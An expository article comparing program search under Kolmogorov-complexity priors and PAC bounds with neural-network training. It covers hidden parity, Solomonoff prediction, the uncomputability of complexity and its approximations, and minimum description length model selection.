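# Learning short programs with PAC guarantees and Kolmogorov-complexity priors as an alternative to neural networks

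## Learning a rule from examples with programs or with neural networks

Machine learning builds systems whose behaviour comes from examples instead of a programmer's step-by-step instructions. Most of it today relies on neural networks, large formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the examples. An older line of theory suggests searching the programs in some programming language for a short one that reproduces the examples. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, is the ideal measure of "short" here. The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning bounds how often such a program will be wrong on new cases.

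### The learning problem

Both methods address supervised learning, in which an unknown rule gives each possible input (an email, say, or a string of bits) a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". The learner receives m labelled examples and must output its own rule, also called a hypothesis, which is a function from inputs to labels. The goal is for the hypothesis to label new inputs correctly. Labelling the old ones correctly is easy, since a table that stores every example and answers "not spam" to everything else does so perfectly.

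*Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) gives a small example. The task is to find a simple machine that accepts strings of one, three, five and nine zeros, and rejects the empty string and strings of two and six zeros. One solution has the seven strings built in. Another has just two states and accepts any string with an odd number of zeros. Both fit the data, but only the second gives a believable answer for a string of seven zeros.

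To make "how this rule does on new inputs" precise, write D for the probability distribution that the inputs come from, y(x) for the correct label of input x, and h for the learner's rule. The error of h is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh input:

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y(x)], with x from D.

Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody knows D or the full rule y. The learner can compute only the training error, the fraction of its m examples that h gets wrong. Much of learning theory concerns the gap between the two.

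Two assumptions make that gap manageable. The first is that the examples are i.i.d., meaning that each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which is also the distribution of the new cases. A spam filter used on next year's spam violates this assumption. The second is that the problem is realizable, meaning that some rule in the language the learner searches labels every case correctly. This assumption fits poorly when two careful people disagree about a photograph's label. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) adopt both assumptions in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, a recent attempt to make program learning practical, as does much of the classical theory.

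In practice, one also measures finished candidates on a held-out set, which is a set of labelled examples that the learner keeps aside for this purpose only. Singhal and colleagues give their learner 200 labelled examples per task, use 100 to produce candidate programs and hold out the other 100 to choose among them. They then report accuracy on 10,000 further examples, because luck usually raises the held-out score of the best of several candidates a little.

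### Two ways to find a rule

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers and passes it through layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, for instance replacing negative values by zero. The last layer yields a score, which one reads as a label. The weights usually start at random values. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, takes a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is large when the scores are far from the labels. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: whether a slight increase in that weight would raise or lower it, and how steeply. The list of slopes is the gradient, and each step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

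new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch),

where η is a small step size. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times. Nothing in the procedure asks for a network that is simple, or that corresponds to a statement a person would recognise. It does need a loss whose slopes lead somewhere useful.

Program search tests candidate programs directly, without using gradients. The learner fixes a programming language before seeing the data, then runs the language's programs on the training inputs in order of length, shortest first. It stops at the first program that labels every input correctly. Some programs never halt, so the learner sets a time limit on each run and discards any candidate that does not compile or answer in time. Without modification, this search is far too slow for all but short programs.

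A trained network is also a kind of program, so the contrast between the two approaches is not absolute. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2021), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, describe both using an interpreter, a machine that takes a piece of code and an input and returns a label. If the interpreter is a general-purpose computer, the code is an ordinary program. If it evaluates networks, the code lists the network's nodes, connections and constants. Each interpreter assigns a length to every rule it can express, and a rule that is short for one interpreter may be long for another. A program learner therefore differs from SGD in the language it searches and in searching for short code instead of low loss.

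### The proposal in five parts

Stated in full, the case for learning short programs has five components:

- A prior, meaning weights that the learner gives to rules before the data arrive. A rule whose description takes L bits gets weight 2^(−L), so ten extra bits cost a factor of about a thousand.
- A selection rule. The minimum description length (MDL) principle tells the learner to choose the rule that minimises the bits for the rule plus the bits for the data given the rule. If the rule has to fit every example exactly, this comes down to taking the shortest program that fits.
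- A guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ over the sample, the chosen rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases, and the number of examples needed for this grows with the rule's description length.
- A search, some procedure that actually finds the short program.
- A readable output, source code that a person can inspect.

Researchers do not always use all five components together. Pinon and colleagues keep the prior, the selection rule and the guarantee, but deliberately ignore how much computation the search would take. Singhal and colleagues have a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code) propose candidate programs, then pick the one with the lowest held-out error, whatever its length. So evidence for one component is not evidence for the others. A theorem about sample sizes does not show that anyone can find the program, and a program that someone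 finds may still be unreadable.

### Hidden parity

One small problem separates the two methods more sharply than most. Take strings of 100 bits, each bit a fair coin toss. Somebody has picked ten of the 100 positions and keeps them secret. The label is 1 if the number of ones in those ten positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. Theorists call this a parity. With a particular choice of positions, the whole rule in the programming language Python is:

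```python
def label(x):    # x is a list of 100 bits
    hidden = [3, 17, 22, 41, 48, 56, 63, 70, 88, 95]
    return sum(x[i] for i in hidden) % 2
```

The last line adds up the bits at the hidden positions and returns the remainder after division by two. The learner only has to discover the list of these positions. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so 44 bits are enough to specify any one choice.

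No single bit helps the learner predict the label. The strings with a one at position 17 can be paired so that the two strings in each pair differ only at position 41, which is one of the hidden positions. Flipping that bit changes the count of ones in the hidden positions by exactly one, so one string in each pair has label 1 and the other has label 0. Exactly half of the strings with a one at position 17 therefore have label 1, and the same holds for the strings with a zero there. This argument applies to any other position, and to any group of positions that omits at least one of the hidden ten. Someone who knew nine of the ten and read only those nine bits would still guess the label correctly only half the time. Even so, in a sample of 200 strings a few bits will look mildly predictive by chance, and they will mislead a learner that relies on them.

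This is a problem for a method that improves by small steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network on a variant in which each position is randomly assigned to the hidden set or left out. Although the network's single hidden layer was wide enough to represent every such parity exactly, accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, and at around 30 bits training did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. They also proved that the gradient is almost the same whichever parity generated the labels, so it contains very little information about which one is right.

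*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that neural networks can learn parity. It constructs starting weights, without using any knowledge of the hidden positions, from which SGD with small enough batches learns parities in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size). It also points out that the 2017 result does not prove SGD incapable of learning parity. The difficulty is with ordinary training from ordinary starting weights. A learner built on the assumption that the rule is some parity can turn each example into a linear equation modulo 2 and solve for the positions, so the problem is a serious test only for a general-purpose learner, which cannot assume this.

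### Where the ideas came from

The ideas behind this approach date from 1964 to 1987 and were developed for different problems. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, wanted to predict how a long sequence of symbols continues. He based a sequence's prior probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print it. Kolmogorov (1965), in *Three approaches to the definition of the concept "quantity of information"*, wanted to measure the information in a single object, such as the text of *War and Peace*, and defined it as the length of the shortest program that produces the object. By his own account, reported in the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he reached the idea independently. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, brought description length into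 statistics by choosing the model that lets one write down the observed data in the fewest digits.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which classes of rules a machine can learn with high probability and small error in a feasible number of steps. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that any polynomial-time method for finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations is a PAC learner in Valiant's sense. A partial converse followed in 1990, as Keinath-Esmail (2023) recounts in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*: if a class of rules is PAC learnable, and adding a list of exceptions to any rule in the class gives another rule in the class, then such a short-rule method can learn it.

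### What attracts people and what makes them doubt

The first attraction of learning programs is that it can require less data. Pinon and colleagues note that deep learning needs large datasets and ask how much less data a learner using a general programming language could need in principle. Hidden parity illustrates how few examples might be enough. Any wrong set of ten positions agrees with the true label on exactly half of all strings, so each new example eliminates, on average, half of the remaining wrong sets. After 44 examples, about one of the 1.7 × 10^13 wrong sets is expected to remain, and after 64 the chance that any wrong set survives is roughly one in a million. A learner that has some way of checking all the candidates therefore needs very few examples.

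People also like having an explicit formula for the error bound, which depends on the length of the program and the number of examples, and they like getting code. Singhal and colleagues note that one can unit-test the learned program, try it on inputs unlike those in the sample, and edit it, none of which is straightforward with a large table of weights.

The first doubt about learning short programs is whether the search is feasible, since an alphabet of only ten symbols already gives 10^20 strings of length 20. Kolmogorov wrote that the one important disadvantage of his concept of complexity was that it ignores how difficult it is to prepare the program.

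Perception and language tasks may not have short programs. Valiant's example of a skill worth learning was recognising familiar objects such as tables, and he remarked that people who can do this find it hard to say what algorithm they are using. Deep networks have had their great successes on problems of this kind, often with an architecture that suits the data, such as convolutional networks for images. Hidden parity has a three-line program because somebody designed the problem that way, but nobody has written a comparably short program for recognising a table in a photograph, and the theory does not guarantee that one exists.

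## Kolmogorov complexity as a prior over rules

The prior weight 2^(−L) is only as definite as the description length L, and any rule has many programs of different lengths. The natural choice for L is the length of the shortest one, which is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x and a fixed universal machine U, the formal definition is

K(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x,

where |p| is the number of bits in the program p. A string that consists of 01 repeated n times has a program of the form "print 01, n times", whose length grows only by about log₂ n. Most strings have nothing of the kind. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

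The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program p such that U(p, x) = y. The machine receives x as input, so the program has to supply only the information about y that x lacks. If y is x written backwards, K(y|x) is a small constant even when x is random. The complexity K(h) of a rule h is the length of the shortest program that returns h(x) for every input x.

### Weights that sum to at most one

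The weights in a prior must sum to at most one. Giving every binary string of length L a weight of 2^(−L) violates this requirement, because the 2^L strings of each length have a total weight of one, so the sum over all lengths is infinite.

The usual fix is to allow only programs that form a prefix code, a set of strings in which none is the beginning of another. For example, {0, 10, 110, 111} is a prefix code, and its weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to one. For every prefix code the sum is at most one, which is known as the Kraft inequality. Coin tossing gives a short proof. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as bits, the probability that the sequence begins with a particular program p is 2^(−|p|). No sequence can begin with two different programs from the code, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually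 exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most one.

Any collection of programs becomes a prefix code if each program starts with a header that gives its length. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses a header of this type. For a 1,000-bit program, the header can be ten ones and a zero, followed by the number 1,000 in its ten binary digits. The machine counts the ones to find how many digits the length takes up, reads the length, and then reads that many bits as the program. The header is 21 bits long here, and it grows only with the logarithm of the program's length. From here on, K refers to programs in a prefix code.

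### Changing the language

K depends on the machine U, or equivalently on the programming language, and there are infinitely many universal machines. The invariance theorem limits the damage. As Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility*, state it, for any two universal machines U₁ and U₂ there is a constant c such that

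|K_U₁(s) − K_U₂(s)| < c for every string s.

The reason is that one can write an interpreter for the second language in the first. Putting that interpreter in front of the shortest program that outputs s in the second language gives a program in the first language that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and neither interpreter depends on s.

The theorem requires slightly more than universality. It holds for optimal machines, which can simulate any other machine using a fixed number of extra bits. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a universal machine that is not optimal. It runs a program only if the program is written twice in a row, so every complexity doubles and no constant bounds the difference.

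Even then the constant can be large. An interpreter for one practical language written in another may take tens of thousands of bits, which is negligible next to a gigabyte of data but far larger than a rule as short as hidden parity. A difference of only 100 bits changes a rule's prior weight by a factor of about 10^30. For short data, the theorem therefore gives almost no protection against the effects of choosing a different machine. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) calls complexity "extremely sensitive" to this choice.

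In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), Solomonoff treats the choice of reference machine as an opportunity to build in prior knowledge. He recommends giving short codes to concepts that are likely to be useful. For example, someone who suspects that the true rule is a parity can add a one-word instruction for parities. If they are right, the rule has a shorter description and the learner makes fewer errors. This is sensible advice, but it means that some of the learning takes place before the data arrive. It also leaves open whether there is any independent reason to favour simple rules.

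### Labels given inputs

In supervised learning, the learner is given the inputs and has to explain only the labels, so the right quantity is K(labels | inputs). Hidden parity is an example where conditioning on the inputs makes a large difference.

Suppose the learner has 1,000 examples, each a random string of 100 bits with its parity label. Describing the inputs and labels together takes about 100,000 bits, because random inputs almost certainly have no shorter description. Given the inputs, listing the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits, but the parity program is enough to compute them. That program is about 110 characters of Python, or some 900 bits, and a terser language would need little more than the 44 bits for the positions and a routine that adds up bits.

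If the labels are instead fresh coin tosses, there is nothing to learn. The joint description then grows by less than one percent, to about 101,000 bits, which a rough estimate of complexity would easily miss because only a small part of that description is relevant to learning. The conditional description grows from the length of the parity program to about 1,000 bits.

Photographs and emails have plenty of structure, but most of it has no bearing on the labels. Solomonoff considers learning from pairs of questions and answers, such as descriptions of mushrooms paired with "edible" or "poisonous". His first solution models the pairs as whole objects and then derives the probability of an answer. His second gives weights directly to functions that turn a question into a distribution over answers. He remarks that the first seems to do more work than necessary because it exploits regularities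 in the questions that the task never uses, although which regularities are easier to find depends on the problem.

### Solomonoff's predictor

A prior over programs can make predictions without choosing any one program. Solomonoff's does so for a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time. Feed a universal machine with coin tosses as its program, and let P(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Each program whose output begins with x contributes 2^(−|p|) to P(x), where p stops at the last bit the machine needs in order to print x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is

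P(1 | x) = P(x1) / P(x),

where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is a weighted vote among all the programs that have reproduced the sequence so far, and the short ones have the most votes. Some programs print x and then compute forever without printing anything else, so P(x0) + P(x1) is less than P(x). Solomonoff rescales the two so that the predictions add up to one.

How good are these predictions? Suppose that the sequence comes from a source μ, a computable procedure that gives a probability for each next bit in view of the bits before it. Solomonoff proved that the squared gap between his prediction and the true probability, summed over all time steps, has a finite expected value:

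E[ Σ (P(1 | x₁…xₙ) − μ(1 | x₁…xₙ))² ] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ), approximately.

For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the bound is about 347, however long the sequence gets. The expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 35,000 over the whole sequence, even if it is infinite. After n bits, the expected average squared gap per bit is at most 347/n.

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture of all sources includes μ with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). The mixture therefore gives any sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. If a predictor's loss is ln(1/q) when it gave probability q to the bit that occurred, taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) × ln 2. The expected extra loss at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the two predictions, so summing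 over the steps and dividing by two gives the bound.

The bits need not be independent. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, contrast a fair coin, whose next toss does not depend on the past, with an ordered deck of cards, where each card depends on the ones before it. Both count as sources. The bound on total log loss does not even assume that the data have a probability distribution. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that on every individual sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most log(1/w), where w is that predictor's weight. This is a considerable advantage over theorems that require i.i.d. examples.

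The remaining assumption is that the source is computable. Sterkenburg notes that it is hard to evaluate whether only computable sources occur in nature. An alternative is to argue that people can only build computable predictors, so a method that predicts nearly as well as any of them is as good as anyone could ask for.

For questions and answers, the corresponding bound on the total squared error over all symbols of the answers is k ln 2, where k is the length of the shortest description of the source that turns questions into answers. The bound requires no distribution over the questions. Solomonoff explains that a learner trained on algebra does not keep its small errors when the questions turn to linguistics. A source that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description, so k is larger and the bound allows a burst of new errors. The theorem limits the total error but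 not when the errors occur. A user who wants to know next week's error rate on inputs like last week's needs a different kind of guarantee.

Assigning good probabilities is also different from making few wrong predictions. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* bounds the difference between the number of errors Solomonoff prediction makes and the number made by a forecaster who knows the true source. According to Hutter, Solomonoff's theorem did not relate these two numbers satisfactorily.

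Bayes's rule gives a way to update prior probabilities but not a way to choose them. Li and Vitanyi find the universal prior attractive because it can replace any computable true prior with nearly the same results in the long run.

### One short program or many long ones

Solomonoff's vote counts every program, whereas the proposal to learn short programs picks one. For finite strings the two are nearly equivalent. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal prefix machine, fed with coin tosses, prints x and halts:

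m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p that print x.

The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), so m(x) is at least that large. Levin's coding theorem gives a matching upper bound, so −log₂ m(x) equals K(x) up to a constant that does not depend on x. If many long programs together give a string high probability, the string must also have a short program.

Supervised learning needs a conditional version of this. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) examines two definitions of m(x|y). The textbook definition divides a joint distribution m(x, y) by its total for y. Under this definition the coding theorem fails, and the gap between −log₂ m(x|y) and K(x|y) can grow with the length of y. The other definition is a weighted mixture of all the functions of x and y that a program can approximate from below and that sum to at most one over x for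 each fixed y. This mixture satisfies a conditional coding theorem. The difference resembles the one between Solomonoff's two solutions for questions and answers. In supervised learning y would be the whole list of inputs, which is long, so a gap that grows with the length of y is a defect. It is safer to put the weights directly on rules.

Having a short program and having many programs are equivalent notions of simplicity for single strings, but not for sources of data. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights each source by the probability that random code describes it, counting all its descriptions. Switching to another universal machine can change these weights by more than a constant factor, which cannot happen with the weights 2^(−K).

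### How short a consistent rule can be

One can also ask how short a program the learner should expect to find. In a realizable problem the answer is easy, since the true rule fits the sample and the shortest program that fits cannot be longer. With noisy labels it is less obvious. Epstein (2022), in *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers*, considers random samples in which each label depends on its own input, possibly with some chance involved. Let Γ be the complexity of the simplest rule that agrees with every example. He proves that

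H(Y|X) ≤ E[Γ] ≤ H(Y|X) + K(p), up to a logarithmic term on the right.

Here H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy of the labels, the average number of bits of uncertainty left in the whole list of labels once the inputs are known. K(p) is the complexity of the target, which here is the distribution p that the inputs and labels come from.

If each label in the 1,000 parity examples is flipped with probability 0.1, it carries about 0.47 bits of noise, so H(Y|X) is about 470 bits. A program that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, must on average be at least that long, and most of its length is a record of the flipped labels that doesn't help with new inputs. The upper bound means that an exact fit needs little more than the bits that describe the target and the noise, and Epstein constructs cases where it needs about that many. But K(p) can be much larger than the labelling rule requires,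 because it includes the description of how the inputs arise, which for photographs could be far longer than the rule. To avoid memorising noise, a learner must be allowed some errors on the sample. The two-part codes of MDL allow errors but add bits to the code length for them.

### Why no program computes K

K is uncomputable. If a million-bit program could compute it, a larger program could use that one to go through all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity is at least two million bits. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs shorter than two million bits. The extra instructions, including the number two million, take perhaps a few thousand bits, so the larger program is only slightly longer than a million bits. Yet it prints a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print, which is a contradiction.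 A larger threshold gives the same contradiction for a program of any length.

Vitányi reproduces the stronger result that no program can give the correct K for infinitely many strings, even if it never answers on the others. K can still be approximated from above by running every program up to the length of x plus a constant for t steps each, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted. As t grows, this length falls until it reaches the true complexity. In general nobody can tell when it has done so, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt with the right output. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, also call the procedure excessively slow. In practice a learner can count the bits of a program that fits the data, but usually cannot prove that no shorter program fits.

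Vitányi describes work by Teutsch and others showing that a polynomial-time procedure can turn any string into a list of candidate programs, one of which is within a constant number of bits of the shortest program for that string. The procedure does not identify which one, and the learner must still deal with programs that may never halt.

Solomonoff's predictor has the same problem, and a better design cannot avoid it. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence that defeats it by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges to the right answer on it. So a method that eventually learns every computable sequence cannot itself be computable, and every usable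 approximation must fail on some computable sequences.

### Computable stand-ins

The most direct way to make Kolmogorov complexity computable is to add a time limit. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. One can compute it by running every program of suitable length for t steps, though this may be impractically slow. The limit excludes slow programs, so a string that a ten-line program prints after a trillion steps may look random under a limit of a billion. It also weakens invariance, because an interpreter runs more slowly than the program it interprets, so changing the language affects the time limit as well as the length.

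Levin's Kt avoids a fixed limit by charging for time:

Kt(x) = the smallest |p| + log₂(number of steps p takes to print x).

Doubling a program's running time adds one bit to Kt, so a trillion steps add about 40 bits. Kt is computable because printing x from a stored copy gives a finite upper bound, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time can give a lower value. The weights 2^(−Kt) are never larger than 2^(−K), so they still sum to at most one. However, a short, slow rule can now get less weight than a longer, faster one, although speed doesn't make a rule more likely to be true.

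Another option is to give up universality and choose a small language in which every program halts. If the language can express only parities of 100 bits, a program is a list of positions, and the shortest one that fits the data can be found by enumeration. But such a language cannot express other rules, such as a majority vote over the same ten positions, and no invariance theorem guarantees that program lengths in two small languages differ by at most a constant. Vitányi nevertheless counts restrictions of this general type among the sound approaches. He cites an analysis in which restricting the source of the data yields a computable estimate whose probability of being wrong by more than k bits falls exponentially in k, but adds that the analysis was not carried through to concrete classes of models.

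Ordinary file compressors are the most familiar substitute. The size of a compressed file plus the length of the decompressor is an upper bound on the original file's complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi mention a practical method that uses compressed sizes to measure how similar two files are. Vitányi argues that this can work well for natural data if we assume the data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor finds, and nothing like the digits of π. Hidden parity badly violates this assumption. Its labels alone are statistically the same as coin tosses. Including the inputs does not help a compressor that looks for repeated substrings and frequent symbols, because the pattern is neither. Such a compressor would give an estimate of about 1,000 bits for the conditional complexity of the 1,000 labels, which would wrongly suggest that there was nothing to learn.

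Compressors also do badly on short strings, where the overhead of the format exceeds any saving. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues developed the coding theorem method to handle these strings. They run a large collection of small Turing machines, count how often each string comes out, and take minus the logarithm of that frequency as the string's complexity. For machines with at most four states, mathematicians know how long a halting run can last, so any machine that runs longer will never stop. The coding theorem is supposed to justify the step from frequency to program length.

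Vitányi calls this use of the theorem problematic. The theorem holds only up to a constant, which in the standard proof includes the description of a machine that decodes a complicated code. He puts this constant at much more than 100 bits, whereas the complexities in the experiments are below about 20, so the theorem doesn't justify these estimates. He also finds that one version of the frequency formula makes the weights sum to infinity instead of at most one. Zenil and colleagues have checked the method against compressibility. Agreement between the two can support the order in which the method ranks strings, but it cannot show that the constant is small. The method is best regarded as a measure of complexity relative to a particular collection of small machines, which may be useful even though it is not K.

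The resulting tables cover only short strings. For longer ones, the same group uses the block decomposition method, which cuts the data into blocks, looks up each distinct block in the table, and adds the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. This captures structure within blocks and exact repetition between them but loses most other relations across blocks. With 12-bit blocks, ten parity positions scattered over 100 bits would fall into many different blocks, and the method could not connect them.

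Supervised learning would need a conditional version, and the one that Zenil's group proposed for this purpose has a more elementary fault, at least as printed. It uses a table of pairs, each consisting of an input and the output that some machine produced from it. To measure the complexity of X given Y, it adds 1/N for every entry that matches the pair, where N is the size of the table, and takes the logarithm. If the table is a set, each pair occurs at most once, so the measure cannot rank the pairs in the table, which all get the same value, and every other pair gets minus infinity. If repeated entries are allowed, the values can differ, but they are still negative, which a program length can never be. Changing the sign fixes that, but every program still counts equally, whereas the coding theorem weights a program of length L by 2^(−L). A version closer to the theorem would run each program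 with Y as its input and add up 2^(−L) over those that print X.

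## Choosing a rule by minimum description length

A learner with clean labels can require a perfect fit, but one with noisy labels must decide how many errors to accept in return for a shorter rule. A prior over rules does not determine this trade-off. Li and Vitanyi trace the problem to the mathematician John Kemeny, who asked for "a criterion combining an optimum of simplicity and compatibility". Minimum description length (MDL) provides one by measuring both the rule's length and its errors in bits.

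### The two-part code

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the m inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. The sender can first describe a rule h, using L(h) bits, and then list the examples that h gets wrong. The receiver runs the rule and flips the listed labels. If h errs on k of the m examples, there are "m choose k" possible lists, so the logarithm of that number is enough to pick out the right one. It is close to m × H(k/m), where

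H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

is the binary entropy. H is 0 for a rule that makes no errors and 1 for a rule that is wrong half the time. The learner then chooses the rule with the smallest total:

total(h) = L(h) + m × H(k/m).

Sending m binary labels one by one takes m bits, so a rule shortens the message only if it saves more bits than its own length. For hidden parity with a tenth of the labels flipped, H(0.1) is 0.469, so the true rule saves 0.531 bits per example. The Python version is about 900 bits long, so it shortens the message after roughly 1,700 examples. In a language where the same rule takes 100 bits, 190 examples are enough.

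Now suppose there are two candidates. Rule A takes 60 bits and errs on 10% of cases, and rule B takes 200 bits and errs on 5%. H(0.05) is 0.286. If the errors in the sample match these rates, the totals are:

| Examples | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 + 235 = 295 bits | 200 + 143 = 343 bits |
| 1,000 | 60 + 469 = 529 bits | 200 + 286 = 486 bits |

The learner picks A at 500 examples and B at 1,000. B takes 140 more bits to describe but saves about 0.183 bits per example, so the choice flips near 767 examples. Below that number, the learner picks A even though B is more accurate. This caution is warranted because there may be as many as 2^200 rules of B's length, and some mediocre ones can easily look good on 500 examples by luck.

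These totals leave out the bits needed to state the error rate, which the receiver needs to decode the list. There are m+1 possible values of k, so this takes about ten bits for 1,000 examples. The entropy formula overstates the length of the list by a few bits, which partly offsets the omission. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, bound the overstatement by log₂(m+1) bits. For A and B, the full calculation moves the flip by only two or three examples. Zhu and Srebro also require the chosen rule to be right on at least half the sample. Without that condition, a rule that is wrong 90% of the time would get the same total as one wrong 10% of the time, because their lists of errors take the same number of bits to encode.

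### The same choice in terms of probability

The rule with the smallest total is also the most probable rule under the prior 2^(−L). To see this, assume that each label is the output of the true rule, flipped with some probability θ. The probability of the observed labels given h is then θ^k (1−θ)^(m−k). This is largest at θ = k/m, where it equals 2^(−m H(k/m)). Multiplying by the prior gives

2^(−L(h)) × 2^(−m H(k/m)) = 2^(−total(h)),

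and Bayes's rule makes the posterior probability of h proportional to this product. If θ is unknown and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the correspondence becomes exact. The average probability of the labels is then one divided by (m+1) times "m choose k", which is what the list of errors and the statement of k cost together.

The 43-bit gap between A and B at 1,000 examples thus makes B about seven trillion times as probable as A. This much confidence depends on the assumption that every label was equally likely to be flipped, whatever its input.

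### Ideal and practical MDL

In the ideal version of MDL, the hypothesis language is a universal machine and L(h) is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the ideal version can only serve as a standard for other methods. Li and Vitanyi take this view and derive a form of MDL, along with several other principles of inference, as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's predictor.

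Rissanen's practical version replaces the universal machine with a code designed for a class of models that the statistician picks in advance, such as polynomials of each degree with normally distributed errors. The statistician then has to decide how precisely to state each coefficient, since too few digits worsen the fit and too many waste bits. For well-behaved models, the best compromise takes about ½ log₂ m bits per coefficient, so raising the degree shortens the total description only if the better fit saves more bits than the extra coefficient takes.

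Later work replaced many of these two-part codes with universal codes, which compress any data almost as well as the best model in the class without first specifying that model. The standard example is normalised maximum likelihood, which starts from the highest probability that any model in the class gives to each possible data set. These maximum probabilities add up to a number C greater than one, so dividing each by C gives a probability distribution. The resulting code uses log₂ C more bits for every data set than the model that fits it best. No other code has a smaller worst-case excess. The excess is large for a flexible class, because such a class can fit many different data sets well.

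For 1,000 coin tosses with 510 heads, a code for a fair coin uses 1,000 bits. The best-fitting biased coin would need 999.7, but coding with the class of all biased coins adds about 5.3 bits, for a total of 1,005, so there is no reason to infer a bias. With 550 heads, the biased class needs about 998 bits, slightly fewer than the fair coin's 1,000, so minimum description length selects it.

Practical MDL is computable and has a well-developed theory, but it can only find regularities that the chosen class can express. For example, a search over polynomials will never discover a hidden parity. Evidence that practical MDL works is therefore weak evidence that searching through all programs would work.

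In their 1992 paper, Li and Vitanyi reported an early use of the practical version of MDL, in a system that learned to recognise handwritten characters. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that researchers were trying the principle on perceptual data before deep networks became the usual tool for such tasks.

### Fitting noisy labels exactly

A learner that ignores the exchange rate and takes the shortest program that fits every label risks overfitting. Li and Vitanyi give the familiar example of a polynomial of degree n−1, which passes through any n points but will probably be useless for predicting the next one when the measurements are noisy.

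For programs, fitting noisy labels exactly does limited damage. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) assume that a short program h gives the correct labels and that noise flips each label with probability p. They prove that the error of the shortest program that fits the sample exactly tends to 2p(1−p) as the sample grows. With 10% noise, this is 18%, compared with an unavoidable 10% for h and 50% for random guessing.

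The reason lies in the shortest way to record the flipped labels. One method is to store h together with the inputs on which it disagrees with the sample. This would do little harm, because new inputs would rarely match the stored ones. But with 1,000 random inputs and 100 flipped labels, storing some 20 bits of each exceptional input, enough to tell it from the others, takes about 2,000 bits. A shorter program combines h with a pseudo-random function that outputs "flip" on a tenth of all inputs. Different seeds give different functions, and roughly one seed in 2^469 flips exactly the right 100 examples, so specifying that seed takes about 469 bits. This program fits the sample perfectly, but it also flips a tenth of its answers on new inputs. It errs when either the noise or the program flips a label but not both, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

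Manoj and Srebro show by counting information that the shortest program cannot be of some other, less harmful kind. Reproducing the noise alone takes about 469 bits. A program hardly longer than that cannot also record which inputs were in the sample, so it must disagree with h about as often on new inputs as on sampled ones.

When the noise can take any form, they prove only an upper bound on the error, 1 − 2^(−H(p)), where p is now the error of the best short program. The bound is 28% when p is 10%. They do not know whether the error ever exceeds 2p(1−p). They also point out that their program takes absurdly long to run, because it searches all possible functions for its pseudo-random one. The result therefore does not carry over to the shortest fast program, or to the smallest neural network that fits the data.

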